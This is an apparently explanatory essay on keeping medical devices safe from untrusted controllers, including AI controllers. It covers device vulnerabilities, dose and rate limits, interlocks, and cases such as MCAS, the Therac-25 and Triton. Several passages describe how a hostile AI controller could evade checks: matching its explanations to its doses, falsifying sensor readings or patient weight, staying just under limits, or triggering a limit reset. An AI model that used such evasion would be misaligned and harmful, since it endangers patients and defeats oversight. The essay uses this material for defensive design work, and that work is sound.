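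Another stimulator, the Pulsetto, which targets the vagus nerve in the neck, had a similar flaw that same week. Lutra Security's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator Hidden Functionality* (2026) records that the firmware accepted several undisclosed commands that the phone app never sent. An attacker could use them to disable electrical safety mechanisms, according to CISA's summary in Blue Goat Cyber's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator*. Trying every button in the app would not have revealed these commands. To learn what a device will do for a hostile controller, an assessor needs a complete list of the commands its firmware accepts and should test each one without going through the official app.

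Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matters most. CISA rates vulnerabilities on a standard scale from 0 to 10, and on the current version the FL-100 and the Pulsetto each scored 7.2. The Medtronic home monitors, which have no actuator, scored 7.0. The base score reflects how easily someone could exploit a flaw and what that would do to data and functions, but not what a pump or electrode could do to a person. The database entry for the FL-100 lists the effect on the device's integrity as none, which seems to contradict its own description of arbitrary changes to brain stimulation. The copy of CISA's advisory lists the effect as high, so this is probably a clerical error, but an automated tool would pass it along.

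### Whether to keep the device

Official advice depended heavily on how easily a patient or hospital could replace the product. The table covers products that act on the body.

| Product | Official advice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospira Symbiq pump (2015) | Move to another pump as soon as possible | Withdrawal from the market, which Hospira had planned since 2013 |
| Hospira LifeCare PCA pumps (2015) | Assess the risk in local use | Precautions from Hospira |
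| Abbott pacemakers (2017) | Keep the implant and discuss the update at the next regular visit | Firmware installed in the clinic |
| Medtronic defibrillators (2019) | Keep the implant and leave the home monitor plugged in | Updates for some models |
| MiniMed Paradigm insulin pumps (2019) | Replace the pump | A better-protected model |
| MiniMed 600 insulin pumps (2022) | Follow Medtronic's instructions | Precautions for users |
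| FL-100 headset (2026) | Install the latest firmware | An update through the Flow app |
| Pulsetto stimulator (2026) | Contact the maker | None; Pulsetto had not responded to CISA |

The law firm Baker Donelson (2015) noted that Hospira's LifeCare pumps, which give pain relief when a patient presses a button, reportedly had vulnerabilities similar to those in its Symbiq pump. But the FDA urged hospitals to abandon only the Symbiq. Hospira had already stopped making the Symbiq, which may have made that advice easier to give.

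Medtronic's defibrillators had no protection on their radio link, yet FDA advised against replacing them just to remove the flaws. This was sensible, because surgery to remove a working defibrillator carries risks and remote monitoring helps doctors catch dangerous rhythms early. But advice to keep using a device is a judgement about which risk is smaller, and a hospital shouldn't read it as a finding that the device is secure.

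The same reasoning will apply if an implant's controller turns out to be untrustworthy. Most patients will be better off keeping the hardware, with whatever physical limits it had when it left the factory.

### What "no known injuries" means

FDA says in the introduction to its list of alerts that it knows of no injuries or deaths associated with cybersecurity incidents in any of the listed cases, and of no device in clinical use that anyone has deliberately targeted. The list runs from general advice to manufacturers and hospitals in June 2013 to a warning about patient monitors in January 2025, and includes the Hospira, heart-device and MiniMed cases. It doesn't include the 2025 home monitors or the FL-100, though CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the FL-100 flaw by the date of its advisory. OffSeq (2026), a vulnerability-tracking service, dates the firmware that fixed the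 flaw to July 2026, the month before the advisory.

The statement is good evidence that no large, obvious attacks have occurred. Several of these flaws were public for years and affected well over a million devices, and a wave of sudden defibrillator failures would have been hard to miss. The statement also supports the advice to keep implants in place.

It is much weaker evidence about rare or subtle harm. Suppose there have been *n* attacks, and each has a probability *d* that someone recognises it as an attack and reports it. If the attacks are independent of each other:

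P(no reports) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If people would recognise one attack in ten, there is a 5% chance that about 28 attacks would all go unnoticed. If they would recognise one in a hundred, the same is true of about 300 attacks. Nobody knows the true value of *d*. It is likely to be low for the devices with the worst protection, those that don't authenticate commands, because even if they log every command, the log can't establish who sent it.

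A harmful controller might not show up in these figures. FDA's statement is about cybersecurity incidents, and a controller that uses its valid permissions to order a bad dose doesn't exploit a vulnerability.

The reasons for thinking an attack unlikely also apply poorly to insiders such as an AI controller. In 2019 Medtronic pointed out that an attacker would have to be within about six metres, would struggle to predict when the link was active, and would need detailed knowledge of medical devices, telemetry and the heart's electrical behaviour. These were fair points about an outsider, but a controller is already connected, often decides when communication takes place, and has to model the patient's body to do its job. It might lack only one item on the researchers' 2008 list, malicious intent, and it could cause harm without it by making an error or pursuing aims its operator never meant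 it to have.

### What authentication leaves open

The usual remedy for an unprotected command link is encryption and authentication, and devices need both. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading messages, so it would protect the name and diagnosis that researchers obtained in 2008. Authentication lets the device check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and wasn't altered in transit. With a suitable design, the device can also reject an old message that was recorded and resent. Authorisation can then limit what each sender may do, so that a home monitor, for example, can read data but not change the pacing rate.

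If Medtronic's defibrillators had had flawless versions of all three protections in 2019, an attack by a stranger across the room would have failed. But a clinic's programmer, the device doctors use to adjust a defibrillator, could still have changed any setting a doctor could, and the defibrillator could not have detected whether a doctor was using it. A controller taken over by an outsider would pass the same checks, because it would still have its own key.

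The problem is worse when the operator is the adversary. The operator usually issues the keys and decides what each key permits, so better cryptography makes its commands harder to forge but no safer. It can even make the operator harder to replace. If a pump accepts only commands authenticated with keys that one company controls, a patient who loses confidence in that company can't simply connect a different controller, as the owners of older pumps could.

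Authentication does help with an insider in one way, by establishing responsibility afterwards. If every controller has its own key and the device keeps a protected log, an investigator can show which controller sent a command. The FL-100's credential couldn't have identified the sender, because every unit shared it.

Some overrides have legitimate uses, such as calibrating devices in the factory, testing them, and running research that needs unusual settings. For example, in the trial that supported the FL-100's approval, the control group used the same headset with a current that rose to 1 milliamp and then faded to zero. Neither CISA nor the database entry gives a reason for the credential, so it may originally have had an equally ordinary purpose.

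A safety limit that a credential can override constrains only people who don't have the credential. For each limit on a device, an assessor should check whether any key, service mode or software command can lift it, and who has access to that override. If the controller or its operator can lift the limit, it shouldn't count as protection against them.

The advisory recommends Flow's latest firmware without describing what changed, so the public cannot tell whether the update removed the ability to override the limits or removed only the shared credential and left an override that Flow can still use. Either fix would keep out a stranger with a Bluetooth radio, but only removing the override would protect a patient from Flow's own servers.

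## Setting limits on what any controller may command

A command limit restricts what a device will do, no matter who sends the command. It stops both mistaken and malicious commands, provided that neither the controller nor its operator can remove it. Whether they can depends largely on the hardware that enforces it. The limit must also be well chosen, because some limits that look strict still permit a lot of harm.

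### From a hazard to a number

Engineers derive limits from a hazard analysis. They list the ways a device could hurt someone, trace each to its possible causes, and write requirements to prevent it. The FDA worked with university researchers on the Generic Infusion Pump project, which aimed to give manufacturers safety models and specifications to adapt for their own pumps. *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0*, by Arney, Jetley and colleagues, lists the hazards and requirements behind the project's model pump.

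A pump can't enforce a requirement such as "prevent overdoses" until someone turns it into a numerical limit. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers set such limits for a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. They read two years of medication error reports and found 21 that involved a wrong infusion rate. Eleven explained how the error had happened, and six of those involved a misplaced decimal point. The researchers then set each drug's limit 10% above its highest usual dose, to leave room for rounding. The highest usual dose of the painkiller fentanyl was 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, so its limit was 2.2. For a 1 kg baby and a solution of 5 micrograms per millilitre, the pump would warn above 0.44 millilitres per hour.

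Researchers tested the dose limits by programming pumps with deliberate mistakes. All 32 tenfold errors triggered an alert, and none of the 32 correct doses did. Across twofold, fivefold and tenfold errors, 73% triggered an alert. The pumps caught only 24% of the mix-ups in which the researchers entered one drug's rate for another. Errors got through when the correct dose was far below the limit. Dopamine, for example, had a limit of 16.5 and a usual range that started at 2, so a fivefold error at the bottom of the range reached only 10.

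Basing limits on mistakes that people actually made is a good way to guard against human error. The percentage of those mistakes that a limit catches is much less informative about an adversary, which can learn the limit and stay just below it. For an untrusted controller, the designer has to find the worst outcome that any sequence of permitted commands could produce.

### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a controller warms a tank of water by sending commands to a heater. The water starts at 20 °C, and anything above 45 °C is dangerous. The designer could use four kinds of limit:

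| Limit on | Rule for the heater | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single command | No command may raise the temperature by more than 2 °C | One very large mistake | Small commands, repeated |
| The rate of change | The heater accepts one command a minute | Sudden jumps and bursts of commands | A steady climb |
| The running total | The commands in any 60 minutes may add up to no more than 6 °C | Repetition within the hour | A slow climb over many hours |
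| What the current state allows | No heating once the water reaches 40 °C | An ordinary command at a dangerous moment | Danger that the thermometer doesn't show |

With only the first two limits, the controller can heat the water by 20 °C in ten minutes by sending ten commands of 2 °C each. The thirteenth command takes it past 45 °C. Each command is within both limits, so a device that checks commands one at a time accepts them all. If the heater also limits the running total, it rejects the fourth command.

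Limits on relative change can be especially misleading because the changes compound. If each command may increase the heater's power by up to 50%, six commands in a row can multiply it by more than eleven. In the DiabAgent simulations, the pump's interface limited how soon one bolus could follow another, which spaces out doses but doesn't by itself limit the total dose.

A running total requires the device to remember earlier commands. If the heater's count resets on the hour, the controller can add 6 °C just before eleven o'clock and another 6 °C just after. A rolling 60-minute window prevents this. If a restart clears the count, anyone who can restart the device can renew the allowance. The window also has to match how long the effect lasts. Because a well-insulated tank holds its heat, adding 6 °C an hour for five hours would bring the water to 50 °C.

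Insulin pumps and dose calculators deal with this by estimating active insulin, the insulin from earlier doses that is still working. A simple version is:

active insulin at time *t* = Σ *dᵢ* × e^(−(*t* − *tᵢ*)/τ)

Here *dᵢ* is the dose given at time *tᵢ*, and τ sets how quickly its effect fades. A cap on active insulin limits a running total in which each dose counts for less over time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

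Software on the 737 MAX limited each movement it commanded but did not effectively limit their total. The software wasn't AI and nobody meant it to cause harm, but official investigators have documented the case in unusual detail.

The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines made its control column feel too light at high angles of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. When a sensor measured a high angle in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail. The US aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) gives the maximum movement per command as 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing had first set the maximum at 0.6 degrees and raised it in March 2016, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee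 Report* (2020).

MCAS issued each command without accounting for the stabilizer's current position. When the pilots corrected the movement with their electric trim switches, releasing the switches reset the software. This allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer again five seconds later if the sensor still read high.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The crew countered each input but didn't fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died. A false sensor reading also activated MCAS repeatedly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died. French and US investigators later criticised Ethiopia's final report, which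 blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros's *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

In its hazard analysis, Boeing rated unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. The NTSB explains that this rating determines how strict the design requirements are. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer but did not reproduce the sensor failure or the alarms it would set off.

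Global News reported that Boeing's staff had discussed repeated activation, though it wasn't formally part of the required analysis. They ruled out a redesign partly because they expected pilots to react in time. According to findings from the Indonesian investigation quoted by AirInsight, the assessment was that pilots could control each input with the column and then trim it away. That may have been true of each input alone, but the stabilizer's position depended on their combined effect.

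A safer design already existed. Boeing's version of MCAS for a military tanker used at least two sensors and could move the stabilizer only once per activation, the House Transportation Committee found. The redesigned MAX software has similar protections, which correspond closely to the heater's limits:

- MCAS may activate once for each high-angle event, and its nose-down movement during that event can't exceed the total for one command.
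- If the stabilizer moves too far from its position at the first activation, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The crew can then still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.
- If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software also disables MCAS for the rest of the flight.

The limit on stabilizer position is useful because it is based on what the actuator has done. A faulty sensor that swung between high and low could make one long event look like several, but the stabilizer's position would still show the accumulated movement. The software resets this limit by taking a new reference position after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the angle threshold. This rule is reasonable for an aircraft with faulty sensors, but if the controller is an adversary, the designer has to check whether the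 controller could trigger the reset.

### A language model behind fixed checks

In July 2026, Sarkar published LLM-T1D, a simulated insulin controller with a running total and a state-dependent limit between a language model and the pump. Sarkar first trained a conventional reinforcement-learning controller, then trained two small language models, versions of LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3, to imitate and explain its decisions.

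For each decision, a program converts the past hour of glucose readings and other information, such as active insulin, into a structured text prompt. The language model writes a proposed dose and a reason for it. A second program extracts the number, and a fixed safety layer decides what the pump will deliver:

delivered dose = S(proposed dose, patient's current state; patient's limits)

The function S applies ordinary rules and contains no language model. If the proposed bolus would raise active insulin above the patient's cap, S reduces the bolus to the largest amount allowed. If glucose is low and falling quickly, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, S blocks all insulin except the basal flow.

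A separate detector compares the model's explanation with the dose it proposes. If the model writes that glucose is falling rapidly but proposes a large bolus, the system discards the proposal, switches to a low-risk basal rate and calls for human help. The model also has to estimate its own uncertainty.

Sarkar tested the system on 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated adolescents. Failure in these results means glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL:

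| Controller | Adults: time in range | Adults: failures | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional therapy, with meal information | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| LLM-T1D, Qwen3 | 71.3% | 1.70% | 64.1% | 1.60% |
| LLM-T1D, LLaMA 3.1 | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

The language models failed less often than the controller they imitated. Sarkar suggests that putting doses into words smoothed out extreme decisions, but the safety layer could also explain the difference, and the results include no run without that layer. Even the better language model failed more than four times as often in adults as conventional therapy, which had the advantage of receiving meal information. A note describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", so it is unclear how much came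 from new simulations.

Sarkar lists a safety-intervention rate and stress tests on edge cases among the paper's contributions but reports no results for either. The intervention rate would be the most useful figure for judging the safety layer. If the layer changed one dose in five, that would suggest a far less reliable model than if it changed one in ten thousand. Without the stress-test results, there is also little evidence of how the layer performs in the rare situations it exists for. Sarkar's claim that the layer makes the pump "impervious" to isolated hallucinations, the model's confident errors, therefore goes beyond the published evidence.

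Sarkar designed these checks for model error, not for an adversary. A hostile controller could easily defeat the comparison between explanation and dose by writing an explanation that fits the dose, and it could report low uncertainty. The active-insulin cap and the falling-glucose rule are much more promising because they don't depend on the model's own reports. They use the glucose reading, the dose history and the patient's settings, so the controller must not be able to change any of these.

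### Limits that people can override

Hospital infusion pumps have used drug libraries for years, so there is good evidence on how staff respond to the libraries' limits. A hard limit blocks the programmed value, so a nurse has to enter a different one or stop using the library. A soft limit produces a warning that the nurse can override. Many pumps also warn about a large change from the current rate.

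*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. All its authors work for the medical company Baxter.

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden | Share of all reprogramming after alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
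| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

Hard limits account for most of the reprogramming partly because nurses can't simply dismiss them. Many alerts concern changes that a doctor has ordered, and the data don't include reasons for individual overrides, so the high override rates don't prove that nurses were careless. But nurses can easily miss an important warning when more than nine in ten lead to no change.

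Staff can also avoid hard limits by running a pump in basic mode, without the library. They did this for about 4% of the infusions that Souza and colleagues analysed. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, the figure was 11–16%, and staff said the library lacked many of the fluids they used. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a hospital where intensive care units always used the library but other departments bypassed it 34% of the time. The hospital found that some limits were too restrictive and changed them.

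A soft limit gives little protection against an untrusted controller. The controller can dismiss any warning the device sends it, and a patient who has seen a hundred harmless warnings will probably dismiss the next one too. An assessor should therefore count only hard limits as protection, and treat basic mode as another way to lift them.

### Who sets the limit for one patient?

Making every limit hard is difficult because patients need different treatment. Kuitunen and colleagues used only soft limits because babies in intensive care sometimes need more than the usual maximum dose. A hard limit at the same level would have blocked some necessary treatment along with the errors.

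A limit that is wide enough for every patient leaves the most room for harm in those who need the least. One can measure this room as:

headroom = limit ÷ the patient's usual dose

In the Helsinki library, a baby on the lowest usual dose of fentanyl had a headroom of 4.4, and one on the lowest dose of dopamine had 8.25. Insulin needs vary even more. The pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* lets the maximum bolus be set from 0.05 to 30 units, a 600-fold range. A factory limit of 30 units would meet nearly everyone's needs but would hardly protect a small child.

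Personal limits reduce the headroom, but someone has to choose them and keep them up to date. *AIDCare*, a proof of concept for a diabetes care system, includes a calculator that combines a personal formula with a hard maximum:

dose = min(maximum dose, max(0, carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity − active insulin))

The carbohydrate ratio is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and sensitivity is how much one unit lowers glucose. Clinicians set and lock both through an online dashboard. The lock keeps the patient and the algorithm from changing them, but the dashboard's operator may still be able to.

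A controller can also influence its own limit if it supplies the data used to calculate that limit. The Helsinki pumps calculated their limits from the baby's weight, so entering 3.5 kg for a 1 kg baby would raise the maximum permitted rate of fentanyl from 0.44 to 1.54 millilitres per hour.

Personal limits also go out of date. Children grow, and illness can sharply increase the need for insulin, so a tight cap may block necessary treatment. A designer could let a clinician raise the cap for a few days, after which it would return to normal automatically. The designer could also let the controller lower the cap but require a person to raise it. This prevents the controller from increasing its own ability to overdose the patient, though it could still lower the cap until the patient gets too little insulin.

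### Missing treatment and false readings

An upper limit cannot make a controller deliver treatment. A controller that orders no insulin stays within LLM-T1D's cap on active insulin and its rule for falling glucose. Even with no hostile intent involved, simulated adolescents scored 13.5 on an index of high-glucose risk with the LLaMA version, compared with 8.5 under conventional therapy. No cap on insulin could have reduced that score.

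Drug libraries can include lower limits to prevent underdosing, as Kuitunen and colleagues note. But a lower limit has nothing to reject if the controller sends no command, and a fixed minimum would prevent the pauses that insulin treatment needs. The device could instead track the total delivered over several hours and raise an alarm if it falls below what the patient normally needs. That total has to reflect what reaches the body, because the command log can look normal when the tubing leaks. To restore treatment, the device also needs a way to deliver a dose without the controller, as US rules require of ACE pumps.

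State-dependent limits have a different weakness, which is that they can fail when the sensor they rely on is wrong. If a glucose sensor reads too high, a rule against giving insulin when glucose is low may never take effect. The Boeing 737 MAX's electronics could detect a broken sensor circuit, but they marked data from a bent or badly calibrated sensor as valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data. A second sensor helps if the two disagree, but with only two readings it may be unclear which is wrong, and two sensors with the same fault can agree.

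Switching off MCAS when its sensors disagreed was acceptable because the pilots could fly without it. An insulin pump that rejects its glucose sensor's readings must still give a patient with type 1 diabetes some insulin. A dose limit that depends on the glucose reading is therefore safer when combined with a limit on the total insulin delivered over time that doesn't use the sensor, so that a false reading can't remove both protections. The pump should also receive authenticated readings directly from the sensor, because a controller that relays the readings can falsify them.

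## Placing limits where the controller cannot change them

An insulin pump might store its maximum bolus as a number in memory and check each command against it. A controller that can write to that memory can raise the number and then command a larger dose. Moving the number to read-only memory doesn't solve the problem if the controller can replace the program that does the check, because the new program can leave the check out. The FL-100 headset had a similar weakness, since anyone with its built-in credential could override its safety limits.

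A limit in rewritable software is still worth having because it stops a controller from delivering a miscalculated dose, provided the same error doesn't also change the limit. But it doesn't restrict a hostile controller, or an operator that can install new software.

### Interlocks and independence

An interlock is a mechanism that physically or electrically prevents an action unless a condition holds. Door switches in a microwave oven, for example, cut the power when someone opens the door, whatever the oven's program is doing.

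An interlock protects against a controller only if it is independent, meaning that a failure of the controller doesn't make a failure of the interlock more likely. The usual threat to independence is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both. Engineers often estimate its effect with a simple model:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here *p* is the probability that each one fails, and β is the share of failures that affect both. If *p* is one in 10,000 and they fail independently, both fail together about once in 100 million cases. If only 5% of failures affect both, they fail together about once in 200,000 cases, or 500 times as often.

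An adversary can make this worse by attacking whatever the two protections share. If the controller can write to both, they count as one protection, however reliable each is alone.

An assessor can put four questions to any limit, in this order:

1. Who can write to it? This includes anyone who can change the program or circuit that enforces the limit, through settings, service modes or updates.
2. Does it share a processor, power supply or sensor with the controller?
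3. Does changing it need physical presence, such as a person turning a key or holding a device against the patient's chest?
4. Does it fail closed? A limit fails closed if it blocks the dangerous action when it loses power, loses its sensor or breaks.

Checking first whether the controller can rewrite a limit saves work. If it can, the limit gives no protection against the controller, even when the limit runs on a separate processor with its own battery.

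### Rate limits in pacemakers

Pacemakers are a good test of these questions because manufacturers have been building interlocks into them for decades. The hazard is runaway, a malfunction in which the device paces far too fast. *"Runaway" in a Modern Generation Pacemaker* (1979) describes episodes in which a pacemaker produced up to 500 pulses a minute. The patient's heart often beat more than 200 times a minute, and the patient lost consciousness.

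The engineer Wilson Greatbatch patented a protection against pacemaker runaway in the 1960s. *Rate limited pacer* (Hartlaub, McDonald and Hudziak, 1982), a later patent assigned to Medtronic, describes one version of his design. A circuit sits between the part of the pacemaker that sets the timing and the part that delivers the pulses, and it keeps pulses above a preset rate from reaching the heart. According to Hartlaub and colleagues, manufacturers widely adopted this kind of protection, and it prevents any single component failure from causing a life-threatening runaway.

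By then, doctors could reprogram a pacemaker without surgery, and the device kept its rate in memory that electromagnetic interference could alter. Hartlaub and colleagues therefore put a new limiter in the same place, after the timing logic. It caps the output at about 153 pulses a minute. To protect against missing treatment as well, the limiter starts pacing by itself at about 53 pulses a minute if the timing logic sends no pulse for two seconds.

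The timing logic can also switch the limiter off through an override signal, even though the limiter is a separate circuit meant to restrain that logic. Hartlaub and colleagues included the override because some diagnostic tests need rates outside the safe range.

Baker and Ternes (2003), in *Method and Apparatus for Safely Disabling Runaway Pacing Protection*, a patent application from Cardiac Pacemakers, Inc., deal with a similar override. They say newer devices usually limit pacing to 180 to 200 beats a minute. Some implants can also stop tachycardia, an abnormally fast rhythm. To test this function, a clinician induces tachycardia with rapid pulses, which requires a rate above the limit. Baker and Ternes call switching off the limit "inherently unsafe" because a fault during the test could leave the patient without that protection indefinitely.

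Their solution is to have two hardware counters that start when the software disables the protection:

- The short counter restores the protection after 0.5 to 2 seconds unless the software resets it. To do so, the software has to write two particular values in the right order, which a crashed program is unlikely to keep doing.
- The long counter restores the protection after 5 to 60 seconds, however often the software has reset the short one.

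If a counter runs out, the device also registers a fault, and the software can't disable the protection again until the microprocessor clears that fault.

| Question | Hartlaub and colleagues | Baker and Ternes |
|---|---|---|
| Who can lift the limit? | The timing logic | Software on the microprocessor, for up to 60 seconds at a time |
| What does it share with the controller? | The clock | The clock, unless the designer adds another |
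| Does lifting it need physical presence? | The patent describes no such requirement | The application describes no such requirement, though the test is for a clinician |
| Does it fail closed? | Not entirely; an override line stuck at zero disables the limiter | Yes, if the hardware alone can restore the protection |

The counters protect well against software that crashes or gets stuck, but much less well against hostile software, because the same microprocessor disables the protection and clears the fault afterwards. The counters limit the length of each unprotected period, but Baker and Ternes describe no limit on the number of periods. The counters also send their signal to the block that contains the microprocessor, so anyone assessing a real device would need to check whether a circuit or a program in that block acts on the signal. Requiring the clinician to do something at the patient's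 side before each test would substantially improve the protection.

The clock is a less obvious weakness. In the design by Hartlaub and colleagues, the limiter counts ticks of the same crystal clock as the timing logic to measure the time between pulses. If that clock ran at twice its normal speed, the limiter would allow about 307 pulses a minute without detecting a fault.

A battery can be a common cause too. Vijayaraman, Vaidya and colleagues, in *Runaway pulse generator malfunction resulting from undetected battery depletion*, report two patients whose pacemakers produced bursts of 2,400 and 2,600 pulses a minute. The pulses were too weak to make the heart beat. *Runaway pacemaker* describes four more patients, with rates of about 2,000 a minute, and suggests low battery voltage as a possible cause. Neither report establishes that a rate limiter failed. But the pulses came at more than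 ten times the usual limit, and an obvious possibility is that the limiter ran on the same battery as the timing circuit and failed with it.

The current international standard for pacemakers requires less than these patents describe. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Implants for Surgery* (2021) reproduces the text of ISO 14708-2:2019, which requires a feature that limits the pulse rate "in the event of a fault within the device". The manufacturer must declare the limit and its tolerances. SIST's *Implants for surgery* (2022) records that Europe adopted the same edition without changes. Another part of the series, ISO 14708-6, covers features for treating fast rhythms.

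The clause on runaway sets no maximum rate, doesn't require separate hardware and doesn't cover overrides. A harmful command from a legitimate controller isn't a fault within the device, so a pacemaker could presumably satisfy this clause with a limit that its controller can switch off. An assessor can still start with the declared rate and ask the manufacturer whether it holds in every mode, including test modes.

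### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, is the best-known case of a manufacturer relying on software in place of hardware interlocks. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed its accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat a patient with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing an electron beam roughly a hundred times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

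An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam, along with mechanical interlocks. AECL left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died from their injuries.

One of the faults could leave the machine with mismatched settings if the operator corrected the type of treatment within a few seconds. The Therac-20's software had the same fault, but it was only a nuisance there because the hardware shut off the beam and sometimes blew a fuse.

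The older machine's good record did little to show that its software was safe, since the interlocks had been hiding the software's mistakes. The same could happen with an AI controller. After several years without an overdose, someone may suggest removing a hardware limit to save money or space. But if nobody has recorded how often the limit took effect, those years are weak evidence that the controller is safe without it.

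AECL's safety analysis made this harder to notice, because it considered computer hardware failures but left out software errors. After the accidents, AECL added hardware protection, including a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

### The Triton intrusion

Separate hardware can also lose its independence after installation. In June and August 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers that run the shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East with malware called Triton, or HatMan, according to an FBI notice. The US government has attributed the malware to TsNIIKhM, a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

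ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the US government's analysis of the malware, explains that disabling a safety system doesn't by itself disturb a plant that is working properly. Physical harm occurs only if the process also goes wrong while the safety system is down. To cause that harm, an outside intruder has to compromise both the safety system and the process controls. An AI that runs the process already has the process controls, so it is even more important to keep the safety system independent.

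The plant's safety controllers had a physical key switch. Engineers turn the key to PROGRAM to change the controller's software and back to RUN to prevent changes. A copy of the official advisory at GCVE states that the malware needed the switch to be in PROGRAM. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the switch was in PROGRAM during the attack and that the plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against standard practice. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* states that the safety system detected a mistake by the malware. The safety system then shut the process down, as a system that fails closed should.

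The key switch was a good safeguard, but someone had left it in PROGRAM. This is an easy mistake to make, because plants change and engineers need to update their safety systems. ICS-CERT acknowledges that operators can rarely leave the key in RUN permanently, and warns that none of its recommended measures is a complete solution. ICS-CERT and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security both pass on advice to display an alarm whenever the switch is in PROGRAM and to remove and secure the key.

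For a medical device with a similar switch, an assessor should ask how often normal care requires someone to unlock it, and who would notice if it stayed unlocked. The wiring also matters, because a switch that breaks the circuit for writing to memory stops every change, while one that only reports its position to a program works only if the program enforces it. Turning the key back doesn't undo changes already made, so the device also needs a way to check its limits after each service.

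### A separate safety chip

A pacemaker's rate limiter can work with only a clock, but judging an insulin dose also takes information about the patient. *Safety-Driven Architecture for Implantable and Wearable Medical Devices* (Jha, Kim and colleagues, 2017), a Princeton University patent application, describes a second processor that makes this judgement.

The host processor runs the treatment software but has no connection to the actuator. It sends all its commands to the safety coprocessor, a physically separate chip that passes on only those that break no rule. The coprocessor reads the sensor data directly from the line between the sensor and the host. If it finds a violation, it can block the command, raise an alarm or restart the host, and it can allow a basic flow of insulin to continue.

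Some of the coprocessor's rules concern the host's behaviour, such as which steps the software may take, in what order, and when it may use the pump. Others concern the patient, such as how much insulin is safe at the current glucose level. The coprocessor can also schedule a rule to be checked later, which is useful for harm that isn't visible when the command arrives.

Jha and colleagues built a prototype pump and connected it to a simulated patient. In one test, a flaw in the host's software sent the program straight to the maximum dose. The host hadn't reported that it was entering its dosing step, so the coprocessor blocked the command.

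In another test, the simulated patient received a bolus at 7:40 pm and then skipped dinner. The coprocessor checked an hour later, found that glucose had fallen and raised an alarm. Without a response, glucose dropped to 83 mg/dL by about midnight. That is still above 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, so the test is better evidence of early detection than of rescue from a dangerous low. It also involved only one simulated patient, and the insulin was already in the body when the alarm sounded.

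The first test shows a more serious problem if the controller can't be trusted. The coprocessor caught the fault because the host's report didn't match its command, but a hostile host could send a report that does match. The safe range for a dose also depends partly on the host, which reports whether the insulin is for a meal or for background needs. The rules about the patient are harder to get around because they use readings that don't come through the host. But both chips rely on the same sensor, so if it reads too high, both will have the wrong reading.

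A better version for this purpose would set a maximum dose that applies whatever the host reports, and would keep its own count of the insulin delivered. Its designer would also have to decide who may change the rules. Jha and colleagues expect medical professionals to choose the values for each patient. This is sensible, but the chip then needs a way to accept changes. If those changes arrive through the host or the operator's ordinary update service, the chip still depends on that channel, even though it is physically separate.

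### The costs of fixed hardware

The Princeton coprocessor drew less than 0.1 milliamps on average. That is about 3% of the energy used by a pump that drains a 2,500 milliamp-hour AA battery in a month. The coprocessor also added a delay of 4.2 milliseconds, which hardly matters for insulin delivery.

An implant has much less energy to spare. Suppose its battery holds 1,000 milliamp-hours and has to last for years. A constant draw of 0.1 milliamps alone would drain it in about 14 months. The coprocessor's chip uses only about 0.9 microamps in deep sleep, so a design that rarely woke it could use little enough energy to be practical. A pacemaker would probably have to wake it for every heartbeat, though, so a simple circuit makes more sense there. The limiter that Hartlaub and colleagues designed needs a 12-stage counter and a few logic elements. It also takes up less space than a second processor,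 leaving more room for the battery.

A simple circuit is also easier to check. An engineer can work through everything a counter and a few gates could do, which is much harder with a processor that runs updatable rules. The drawback is that the circuit has very little information about the patient.

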